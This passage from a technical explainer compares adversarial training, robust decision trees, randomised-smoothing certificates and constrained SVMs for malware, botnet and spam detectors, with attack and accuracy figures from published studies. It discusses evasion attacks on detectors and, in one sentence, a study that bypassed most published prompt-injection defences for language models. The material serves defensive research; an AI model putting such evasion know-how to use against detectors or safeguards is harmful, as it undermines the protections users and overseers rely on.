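| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware (gradient attack) | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

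The unrealistic attacks worked as well as the realistic ones for botnets, helped somewhat for text and hardly helped for malware. Generating four times as many unrealistic attacks made no lasting difference for text or malware. A company therefore can't always make up for unrealistic attacks with more computing power.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing which features the attacks changed and by how much. On botnet traffic, both kinds of attack changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, although none of the gradient attacks obeyed the rules of real traffic. On malware, the two kinds of attack moved the features in quite different directions, and the realistic attack moved them much further. The gradient attack's uncertainty set therefore did not contain the changes that the realistic attack made.

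The malware test was also less favourable to gradient attacks because the detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore generated these attacks against a neural network of similar accuracy, so the attacks did not target the forest's own weaknesses. This probably does not explain the whole result, because an attack that needed no gradients and obeyed known rules of the file format did not help either. That attack also took 36 seconds per example, almost as long as the 45 seconds for the realistic attack.

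The 95.2% for malware may be too optimistic, since training and testing used the same realistic attack. Bostani and colleagues tested Android detectors against two realistic attacks. PK-Greedy, the code-inserting attack from Pierazzi and colleagues, has access to the detector's weights. EvadeDroid also edits apps but requires no knowledge of the detector. The study covered neural networks, linear SVMs and decision trees, with either 10,000 features chosen from DREBIN's list or a compact set of 379 features called RAMDA. To train detectors on unrealistic attacks, the study used the gradient attack and JSMA, a feature-space attack that usually fools a model by a smaller margin.

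The table shows how much robust accuracy the neural networks gained from training, for JSMA and the two realistic attacks. The change limit, which is the number of features the attacker could change, was the same in training and testing.

| Features | Change limit | Attack used in training | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | JSMA (unrealistic) | 59.3% | 48.4% |
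| 10,000 | 50 | PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 80 | JSMA (unrealistic) | 36.3% | 50.9% |
| 10,000 | 80 | EvadeDroid | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| 379 | 90 | JSMA (unrealistic) | 47.8% | 61.0% |
| 379 | 90 | PK-Greedy | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| 379 | 50 | JSMA (unrealistic) | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| 379 | 50 | EvadeDroid | 86.0% | 84.8% |

With 10,000 features, training on PK-Greedy protected against that attack and almost no others, while training on the unrealistic attack protected against both. With 379 features, training on EvadeDroid worked best. Bostani and colleagues therefore reject the general claim that realistic attacks are better for training. Unlike Dyrmishi and colleagues, they also found that a larger share of unrealistic attacks in the training data often made neural networks more robust.

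The one consistent advantage of training on realistic attacks was that it did little damage to accuracy on unattacked apps. The linear SVM with 10,000 features had an F-measure of 86.1% after ordinary training, 85.1% after training on the realistic PK-Greedy attack and 72.6% after training on the gradient attack. But training on the gradient attack improved its protection against PK-Greedy by 46.1%, compared with 9.7% for training on PK-Greedy itself. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, found a similar trade-off in detectors that read a file's raw bytes, according to Bostani and colleagues.

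The two main studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They used different operating systems, models and training procedures, but both found that training works when its attacks change the same features as the attacks the detector will face. A company needs some realistic attacks to check whether its unrealistic ones meet this condition, but testing takes far fewer than training. Generating a thousand, the number Bostani and colleagues started from in their tests, would take about 56 hours at 200 seconds each. The sensible plan that takes the least work may therefore be to train on unrealistic attacks and test on realistic ones, but the company still has to build a realistic attack.

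### Decision trees have no gradient to follow

Many security products use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether a file imports more than 20 functions, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score. An ensemble, such as a random forest or a set of boosted trees, combines the scores of many trees. If a file imports 30 functions, reducing the number to 29 doesn't change the result of that test. The score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack can't use it to choose which way to change the features.

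For a single tree, finding the worst permitted change is easy. It takes only computing the change needed to reach each leaf and picking the most damaging leaf within the limit. In an ensemble, the same edited file must reach a leaf in every tree, and a change that helps the attacker in one tree may hurt in another. With 100 trees of 8 leaves each, there are $8^{100}$ combinations of leaves, or about $2\times10^{90}$, although many are contradictory. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that finding an evasive change is NP-complete. Their exact method uses a mixed-integer program solver, which can take far too long to run for every training example.

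Robust tree training avoids the full search by accounting for attacks as it chooses each question in the tree. Suppose a training set has 50 malicious and 50 harmless files. One question separates them perfectly, but all 50 malicious files are close enough to its threshold for an attacker to move them across. A second question misclassifies five files, and an attacker could move only three more across its threshold. An ordinary algorithm chooses the first question because it makes no errors, while a robust algorithm chooses the second because its worst case is 8 errors instead of 50.

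Even this calculation becomes hard when many files are near a threshold, because each could end up on either side. Twenty such files allow about a million arrangements. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Hongge Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) approximates the worst case for boosted trees by checking only four arrangements: every file stays where it is, all the nearby files go left, all go right, or all switch sides. The training algorithm then picks the question whose worst result across the four is best. On standard data sets, attackers needed considerably larger changes to fool the resulting trees than to fool ordinary ones.

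Their method lets every feature rise or fall by the same amount, which suits pixels better than security data. A spammer can make a message longer at almost no cost, but has to pay to rent more servers. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer set separate limits for raising and lowering each feature, based on how much the change would cost an attacker. In a test on Twitter spam, this training made evasion 10.6 times as costly as it was for the baseline model, and gave higher accuracy and fewer false positives than the 2019 method. This is the closest robust optimisation has come to treating attacker costs as prediction games do, and it needs no equilibrium. The designer must still estimate the costs, and the figure of 10.6 depends on those estimates.

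Companies that use trees can train them robustly, but they need specialised software instead of the usual tree libraries. These methods also set limits on features, but do not solve the problem of turning a changed feature vector back into a working file.

### Choosing the settings without seeing the attacks

A security company choosing an uncertainty set has no equivalent of the usual limit for images, which keeps the changes hard to see. Researchers who work on yes-or-no features usually limit how many the attacker may change, but Pierazzi and colleagues show that this number is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Their attack had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN with more even weights, but it still succeeded with every app it managed to edit. One inserted piece of code can change many features at once, and the edited apps still had mostly ordinary sizes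 and structures.

Researchers can agree in advance on how many features an attacker may change. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android detectors in which the limit is 25, 50 or 100 of 1,461,078 features. A detector qualifies for this feature-space test only if it flags no more than 1% of harmless apps. A separate track attacks the app files themselves. These rules make results comparable, but a company can't use them to predict how many features a criminal will change next year.

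A company normally chooses settings by trying several and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. But held-out data contains old attacks, and attackers will adapt to the new detector only after its release. Brückner and colleagues had a similar problem because their held-out email gave almost no information about the attacker's costs. A company could generate its own attacks for tuning, but settings that work against those attacks may not work against others. In results from Bostani and colleagues with 10,000 features, tuning against PK-Greedy alone would have favoured a network that gained almost nothing against EvadeDroid.

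Small changes in a setting can also have large effects. Bostani and colleagues trained decision trees on the 379 features with different limits on how many features could be changed, then tested them against PK-Greedy. Robust accuracy was 58.1% with a limit of 50 features, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. They fixed the random seed instead of averaging over repeated runs, so the drop may partly be chance, but a company that releases a single model is exposed to chance too. An early study of neural networks, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), found that adding more attacked samples to the training data could undo an initial improvement. In some networks, the share of successful attacks rose again to as much as 79%.

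Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and ran more than 3,000 tests, which took over six months on powerful hardware. Trying every combination of their settings would have required nearly 27,000 models, or more than 13 years at the same rate. A company would test far fewer combinations, but it would have to repeat the tests regularly. Malware detectors lose accuracy as malware evolves, so companies retrain them, which changes the weights that the attacks exploit. The collection of harmless code that Pierazzi and colleagues assembled remains suitable only as long as the detector's weights do not change much. If the company adds features to the detector, it also has to work out how each possible edit affects them.

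### Tests that make a detector look safer than it is

A detector may resist an attack because it is hard to fool or because the attack is poorly suited to it. Suppose a defence rounds every input before passing it to a neural network. Small changes to the input then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack fails, although a different attack might succeed easily. A gradient attack would fail against an ensemble of ordinary decision trees for the same reason, even without robust training.

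*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recently accepted defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. It broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Adversarial training held up in its tests. In response, other researchers began designing attacks for each specific defence, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past thirteen defences whose designers had already tried such attacks. Defences for language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed twelve defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of them with a success rate above 90%, although most had originally reported rates near zero.

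Tests on malware can also overstate robustness, because an attack can fail when the editing tool breaks the file. The tool that Pierazzi and colleagues used to insert code failed on 10.5% of apps in their easiest setting and 26.7% in their hardest, which involved Sec-SVM. They left these apps out of their results. A company that counted every failure as a successful defence would have reported a robust accuracy of 26.7% for Sec-SVM, when the true figure among the apps the tool edited successfully was zero. *DroidBreaker* (2026) finds that many earlier attacks on Android detectors produce apps that can't be rebuilt or no longer work properly, while attacks that make smaller edits often have little effect. It presents an attack that avoids these faults and works at scale. Detectors that looked robust against the older tools may therefore need new tests.

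Bostani and colleagues describe further mistakes in malware studies. One is to assume that an attacker who knows the model is always the most dangerous. In most of their tests of neural networks trained on the gradient attack with DREBIN features, EvadeDroid was more effective than PK-Greedy, even though it uses no knowledge of the detector, because it could make different edits. Another mistake is to treat an attack as realistic just because the malware still works. If the attack adds permissions that the app never uses, a simple filter can remove them before classification, so resistance to this attack has little value.

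A third mistake is to credit training with robustness that the detector already had. Bostani and colleagues correct for this by dividing the improvement by the room for improvement, where $R_v$ is the robust accuracy before adversarial training and $R_h$ is the robust accuracy after it:

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times100$$

If training raises one detector's score from 70% to 76% and another's from 10% to 55%, the first has made 20% of its possible gain and the second 50%. The formula is useful for deciding whether adversarial training was worth the effort, but a company choosing a detector to release would still want the first, because its final score is higher.

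### What toolkits supply

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library that IBM released in 2018, removes much of the programming from these experiments. It contains ready-made attacks and defences, including adversarial training, and works with the common libraries for neural networks and decision trees. To run a gradient attack on a neural network, a developer mainly has to put the data into the right format.

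Dyrmishi and colleagues used a gradient attack from ART, which they modified slightly for the botnet task so that it stopped as soon as it fooled the model. The attack took 0.002 seconds per malware example. When they checked the results against known rules for network traffic and Windows files, none of the attacked examples satisfied them. ART had run the attack as requested, but it had no description of what a valid file looks like.

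Other toolkits cover part of this gap. TextAttack, used for the text attacks in the same study, produces real sentences because replacing a word with a synonym is easy to automate. MoEvA2, the gradient-free attack, accepts rules about which features can change and how they depend on one another, but an expert must write them. Even a feature vector that obeys these rules may not correspond to any working program. For Windows malware, the only attacks that clearly improved the detector came from a separate program that edited the files and ran each one in a sandbox.

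## What do robust models cost in accuracy, data and running time?

A robust detector can keep costing a company money after the company has trained and built it. It may flag more harmless files than a standard detector, miss more ordinary malware, need more labelled examples or take longer to check each input. The company pays for any extra false alarms every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

### Accuracy when nobody attacks

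Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unattacked inputs. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on unattacked photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some tasks no training method can avoid such a loss of accuracy. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each a random number whose average is shifted slightly from zero towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a shift of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. A single one is nearly useless, but their average has the same sign as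 the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses the lean, so the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so this shift cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can do much better on unattacked inputs and stay robust. One with 99% accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier must side with the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look just like those cases, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak features the other. The classifier sides with the weak features again, and this time it is wrong. Its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if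 the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's error without an attack is at most $\delta$,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

More data would not remove this limit, which holds even for a learner that knows the distribution exactly. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when data are scarce, because the attacked examples act as extra training data. The benefit faded as they added real examples, as did the advantage of the Nash spam filters.

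### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that the conflict disappears when the classes are far enough apart. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the usual tests, the attacker may change each value by at most 0.031. Three other image collections also had wide gaps between classes, once the researchers excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images.

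Suppose inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An attacker who moves an input by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still classifies it correctly. The example from Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition, because its weak features can take any value and the classes overlap.

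The argument proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but building the classifier it constructs requires knowing every possible member of each class. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to training methods that generalise poorly to new images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised one robust network's accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout was still more accurate without an attack, at 96.7%.

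Security data probably do not have such gaps between classes. Many programs can share the same features, as Pierazzi and colleagues noted, so a malicious program and a harmless one may look identical to the detector. Malware authors also deliberately copy the features of harmless software, and nothing limits them to small changes. So even if the loss is avoidable for photographs, it may be unavoidable for a malware detector unless its designers find features that attackers cannot imitate.

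Even a small loss of accuracy would matter to a large mail provider. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a neural network that identifies the type of an email attachment so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. If robust training lowered the accuracy of such a model by two percentage points, the model would misidentify 20 million more files in every billion.

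Measured accuracy losses vary widely in security applications. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that strong adversarial training reduced the share of malware caught by 32–44% in detectors that adapt as malware changes, and calls this the main practical drawback of the defence. In the tests for *RoMA* (2025), which identifies the source of a piece of malware, ordinary networks were more accurate on unattacked files than most adversarially trained ones, but RoMA's own adversarially trained network was the most accurate of all.

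### What false alarms cost

Overall accuracy can hide the errors that are most expensive for a security company. Suppose robust training raises a detector's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, this change would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But if the detector checks 1,000,000 harmless files a day, false alarms would rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a day. If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss each one, the extra 2,000 would take about 167 hours of work a day.

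False alarms also make real ones harder to find. If 1,000 malicious files arrive each day and the original detector catches 900 of them, 47% of its alarms are real. If the robust detector catches 950, only 24% of its alarms are real, even though it misses half as many malicious files.

Robust training pays only if it prevents losses larger than these costs. Let $N$ be the number of harmless inputs a day, $\Delta f$ the rise in the false positive rate and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Let $A$ be the number of attempted evasion attacks a day, $\Delta s$ the fall in the share that succeed and $c_s$ the loss from a successful one. The robust model is worth using if

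$$A\,\Delta s\,c_s\ >\ N\,\Delta f\,c_f+K$$

where $K$ is any other extra daily cost, including the harm from ordinary malware that the robust model misses. At $5 per false alarm, the extra 2,000 cost $10,000 a day. Suppose robust training lowers the success rate of evasion from 60% to 20%, and a successful attack costs $500. Each attempt then costs the company $200 less on average, so it needs more than 50 attempts a day to cover the false alarms alone.

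Computing may add little to this total. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) estimates that its defence would save $401,000 a year, or 82%, compared with adversarial training. By that estimate, adversarial training would cost about $489,000 a year, or $1,300 a day. In this example, seven more attempted attacks would cover the daily cost.

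The benefit of a robust model is much harder to estimate than the false alarms it adds, because a company can count false alarms within a day but may never learn about a successful evasion. Attackers can also respond to the model by switching to changes outside its uncertainty set, which reduces $\Delta s$.

Samsinger and colleagues use a simpler condition that treats all errors as equally costly. If attackers alter a share $\rho$ of inputs, a model classifies $(1-\rho)$ times its ordinary accuracy plus $\rho$ times its robust accuracy correctly. A robust model that loses $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ without an attack and gains $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ under one is better when

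$$\rho\ >\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

They put the threshold for the wide CIFAR-10 network at about 17%. The table applies the same formula to the accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured for ordinary and adversarial training without dropout.

| Images | Ordinary model, no attack | Robust model, no attack | Ordinary model, attack | Robust model, attack | Share of attacked inputs needed |
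|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.3% | 59.8% | 97.2% | 0% |
| House numbers | 95.9% | 91.7% | 2.7% | 54.2% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 43.5% | 19.1% |
| Part of ImageNet | 93.5% | 90.3% | 7.9% | 82.3% | 4.1% |

In practice, the share of inputs that are attacks may well be lower than most of these thresholds. In the phishing study that NIST cites, about 2% of the samples that the detector marked as uncertain were attempts to evade it, and the share among all samples was presumably smaller. The thresholds fall if a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. If it does ten times as much harm, the CIFAR-10 threshold drops from 19.1% to 2.3%. Yang and colleagues expect that designers who face a real trade-off will be tempted to give up robustness for accuracy, since nearly all the inputs they see are natural.

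### How many more examples?

Robust learning may also need more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a task with two classes and $d$ features. The average input of one class is a vector $\theta$, that of the other is $-\theta$, and every feature has bell-shaped noise of the same size. The learner has to estimate $\theta$ from examples.

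A single example can be enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. When there are many features, noise can swamp the signal in each one, so the learner's estimate of any single weight is poor. But the errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up thousands of features. An attacker who can shift every feature by $\varepsilon$ prevents this cancellation by choosing each shift to match the sign of the corresponding weight, including weights that are mostly noise. The learner then needs enough examples to estimate the individual weights well. The required number $n$ satisfies

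$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$, except when the attacker's shifts are very small. Going from 10,000 features to 1,000,000 therefore multiplies the number of examples by roughly ten. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, however much computing power it uses.

The proof assumes features that follow a bell curve and an attacker who can shift all of them slightly. Many malware detectors use yes-or-no features, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar task with such features can be much easier. If every feature is +1 or −1 and the attacker can shift each by less than 1, the classifier can undo the attack by rounding each feature to the nearer value, so one example is enough for robust learning too.

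But when a malware author adds a permission or a web address to an app, the corresponding feature switches completely. Rounding, which would undo a shift from −1 to −0.4, cannot undo this change. Neither result therefore gives the number of examples that a malware detector needs.

Experiments on images support the concern that robust models need more data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. On more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. A security company would find it hard to gather enough data by collecting for longer, because malware changes and old examples become less useful.

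### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to find

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) considers whether the main obstacle might be computation instead of data. It proves that, for a broad set of tasks, a learner can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples whenever one exists. However, the method may have to search exponentially many candidates.

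They then constructed a task for which this slow search seems unavoidable. The data look like bell-shaped noise in almost every direction. In a few hidden directions the two classes are far apart, but their averages, variances and many higher statistics match those of the noise. A classifier that knew the hidden directions would be very robust. An ordinary linear classifier learns the task quickly but is not robust.

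The proof covers algorithms that learn only from statistics of the data, such as the average of some function over all examples. These include most common methods, such as logistic regression, support vector machines and the gradient methods that train neural networks. The number of statistics these algorithms need grows exponentially with the number of features, even for robustness to small changes. The proof does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, though Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for them too.

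*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, a follow-up by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), replaces this restriction on algorithms with a standard cryptographic assumption. It constructs a task that is computationally hard to learn, even though a classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes a related point with a simpler family of tasks. It proves that each task has a perfectly robust classifier and that a linear classifier can learn each task perfectly, but notes that this does not mean an algorithm can learn the robust classifier.

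These two proofs show that even good algorithms cannot be guaranteed to find a robust classifier wherever one exists. Both concern data built to hide the useful pattern from the learner, so they do not show that robust classifiers are hard to find for malware or spam. For a company, the losses measured on its own data are better evidence than either proof.

### Buying a guarantee with repeated runs

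Adversarial training gives no proof that a model will resist an attack nobody has tried. Certified robustness does: it is a proof that the model's output on an input stays the same under every change in a stated set. The method that scales best to large models is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the procedure:

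1. Train an ordinary classifier on inputs with random noise added.
2. To classify a new input, make many copies and add fresh bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of each copy.
3. Run the classifier on all the copies and take the most common answer.
4. Use the votes to calculate a lower limit $p$ on the chance that a noisy copy gets this answer. If $p$ is above one half, certify the answer. Otherwise, abstain.

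The certificate covers every change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. If $p$ is 84%, $R$ is about equal to $\sigma$, and if $p$ is 97.7%, $R$ is about $2\sigma$.

The proof shows that, among all classifiers with the same $p$, the easiest to fool has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ lowers this classifier's vote share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is less than $R$. The result holds for any classifier, including a neural network too complex to analyse directly.

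More noise extends the guarantee but makes the classifier less accurate. Cohen and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet.

| Length of change | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each on the scale from 0 to 255. If the attacker spreads it evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in an image, each value changes by less than 1.

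Certification also takes far more computation than ordinary classification. For each image, Cohen and colleagues ran the model 100 times to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 times to estimate $p$, which took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Certifying 1,000,000 files a day would occupy 174 graphics cards around the clock at 15 seconds per file, or about 1,270 at 110 seconds.

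A company can avoid most of this by taking the vote without calculating a certificate. With 100 runs, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, so two cards could handle 1,000,000 a day. But the classifier abstained on 12% of images, and at that rate 120,000 files a day would get no verdict. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 runs and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie.

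Using fewer runs also reduces the largest change that can be certified. Even if all the copies get the same answer, 50 runs can certify a change of only about $1.1\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence, while 100,000 runs can certify almost $4\sigma$. Other certification methods need only a single pass through the network, but they use much more memory and work only with some kinds of network.

### Certificates for malware and network traffic

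*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applied smoothing to Windows programs with only 50 runs per file. Its detector divides 2,381 features into groups of about 50. In each run, it sets a random fifth of the groups to zero and adds noise to a tenth of the features in the remaining groups. The smoothed detector classified 99.81% of unattacked files correctly, compared with 99.75% for the ordinary one. But the paper's other results imply a false positive rate of about 0.25%, which would still mean 2,500 false alarms a day in the earlier example.

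The certificate is doubtful because Giri and colleagues calculate the radius with the formula above, which Cohen and colleagues proved for noise added to every feature. The malware detector leaves any given feature unchanged in 72% of the runs. If the verdict depends on a feature that is barely above a threshold, a tiny change that moves it below the threshold flips the vote in all of those runs, so the majority can change well inside the certified radius.

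The attack tests give little evidence for smoothing either. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a program that doesn't change what the malware does. The ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. A clear difference appeared only when the researchers also corrupted the features at random, much as they had when training the smoothed detector.

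*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that, in every test, its detector resisted attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to conservative certificates based on only 200 runs. Part of the gap may also arise because the measured figure excludes inputs that the detector got wrong even without an attack, and because the attacks were designed against a different model.

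### Does a certificate amount to security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for certification researchers, that these guarantees do not yet make models secure. Their main reason is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of verdict but does not show whether the verdict is right or whether somebody has already altered the input. A detector that labels every file harmless would receive a certificate for every file, including malware.

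They are right about this, but a certificate can still be useful. Suppose a detector classifies a file as harmless, and the result is certified for changes up to length $R$. If an attacker altered the file by less than $R$, the detector would have classified the original as harmless too. The certificate cannot correct the detector's ordinary mistakes, but it rules out new ones caused by such small changes.

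Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing them which changes cannot succeed. This is a reason to keep certificates private, which a security company can easily do. Secrecy helps less against white-box attackers, who can calculate the certificates themselves.

Another worry is that the word "guarantee" will make users careless about other protections. Cullen and colleagues argue that this false confidence could outweigh the benefit of a limited guarantee. They support this mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with evidence about people who use certified models. A company could avoid the problem by keeping its other defences.

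Their objection about coverage is the most damaging for malware detection. A certificate based on one measure of change may offer little protection against an attacker limited by a different measure. In a worked example, Giri and colleagues calculate a radius of 0.23. An attacker who can alter all 2,381 features reaches that limit by changing each one by less than 0.005. Switching a single yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 is a change of length 1, more than four times the radius, so even if the certificate were valid, it would not cover that change.

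Researchers have begun to design certificates that cover edits to files instead. Giri and colleagues list earlier detectors with guarantees against an attacker who overwrites one stretch of a file or appends bytes to the end. These edits are closer to what malware authors do, but the guarantees still require a limit on the size of the edit. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malicious if it does its damage, so the attacker has no reason to stay within any particular limit.

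## What do deployed security systems use instead?

Security companies can get part of the benefit of robust training without generating attacks. They can limit a model's weights, train it so that added content never makes a file look safer (a monotone model), or represent text so that misspellings matter less. Microsoft has used monotone models in its antivirus product, and Google has used this kind of text representation in Gmail. Companies also rely on frequent retraining, layers of detection and human reviewers, which limit what an attacker gains by evading a model but don't make it harder to evade.

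### What an ordinary regulariser already does

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved the equivalence of robust and regularised SVMs for noise with a limited total size. Suppose the classifier gives example $x_i$ the score $w^\top x_i+b$, and the label $y_i$ is +1 or −1. The noise may change each of the $m$ training examples by some $\delta_i$, but the sizes of all these changes may add up to no more than a budget $c$. Robust training then solves

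$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert_*\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big)$$

and the theorem equates this with

$$\min_{w,b}\ c\,\lVert w\rVert+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big)$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert$ is the most a change of size 1 can move a score, so a change of size $\lVert\delta_i\rVert_*$ moves it by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert_*$. The hinge loss never rises by more than the score moves, and all the changes together can add at most $c\lVert w\rVert$ to the total loss.

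The noise can always reach this limit because the theorem assumes that no straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly. At least one example is therefore on the wrong side of the boundary. Its loss is already above zero and rises one for one as its score gets worse, so using the whole budget on that example adds exactly $c\lVert w\rVert$ to the loss.

The matching regulariser depends on how the budget measures a change.

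| Size of a change | Most damaging change | Matching regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes to all features | Put everything into the feature with the largest weight | Largest absolute weight |
| Straight-line distance | Change each feature in proportion to its weight | Square root of the sum of squared weights |
| Largest change to any one feature | Change every feature by the full amount | Sum of the absolute weights |

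A spammer who deletes a few words makes large changes to a few features, so the best defence is to limit the largest weight. This is why spreading the weight evenly helped the three-word filter. The ordinary SVM instead penalises the squared weights, which suits noise measured by straight-line distance.

The theorem guarantees less protection than it may seem to, because all the training examples share one budget. Across 10,000 training emails, a budget of 50 deleted words covers the loss of 50 words from one message or one word from each of 50 messages, but a real spammer can edit every message. Covering one deletion in each of 5,000 spam messages would require a budget of 5,000, which would also cover the absurd case of 5,000 deletions from a single message. Giving each example its own budget avoids this but changes the problem, and Xu and colleagues consider the resulting solutions too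 conservative. An SVM tuned only for ordinary accuracy may therefore be robust to far less editing than spammers do.

One suggested way to choose the regulariser from data is to split the training set in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and pick the norm that fits the differences. A security company could similarly compare successive versions of the same malware, which would show the changes attackers actually make.

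### Limiting every weight

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied this reasoning to DREBIN, the Android malware detector. Their Sec-SVM keeps the objective of the ordinary SVM but gives every weight a lower and an upper limit:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12 w^\top w+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k^{\text{lb}}\le w_k\le w_k^{\text{ub}}$$

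The constant $C$ sets how heavily training errors are penalized relative to large weights. An attacker who switches $K$ yes-or-no features can lower the score by at most the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights. In the experiments, the largest weight was about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. Lowering a score by 3 therefore takes at least six changes against Sec-SVM, while two might be enough against the ordinary SVM.

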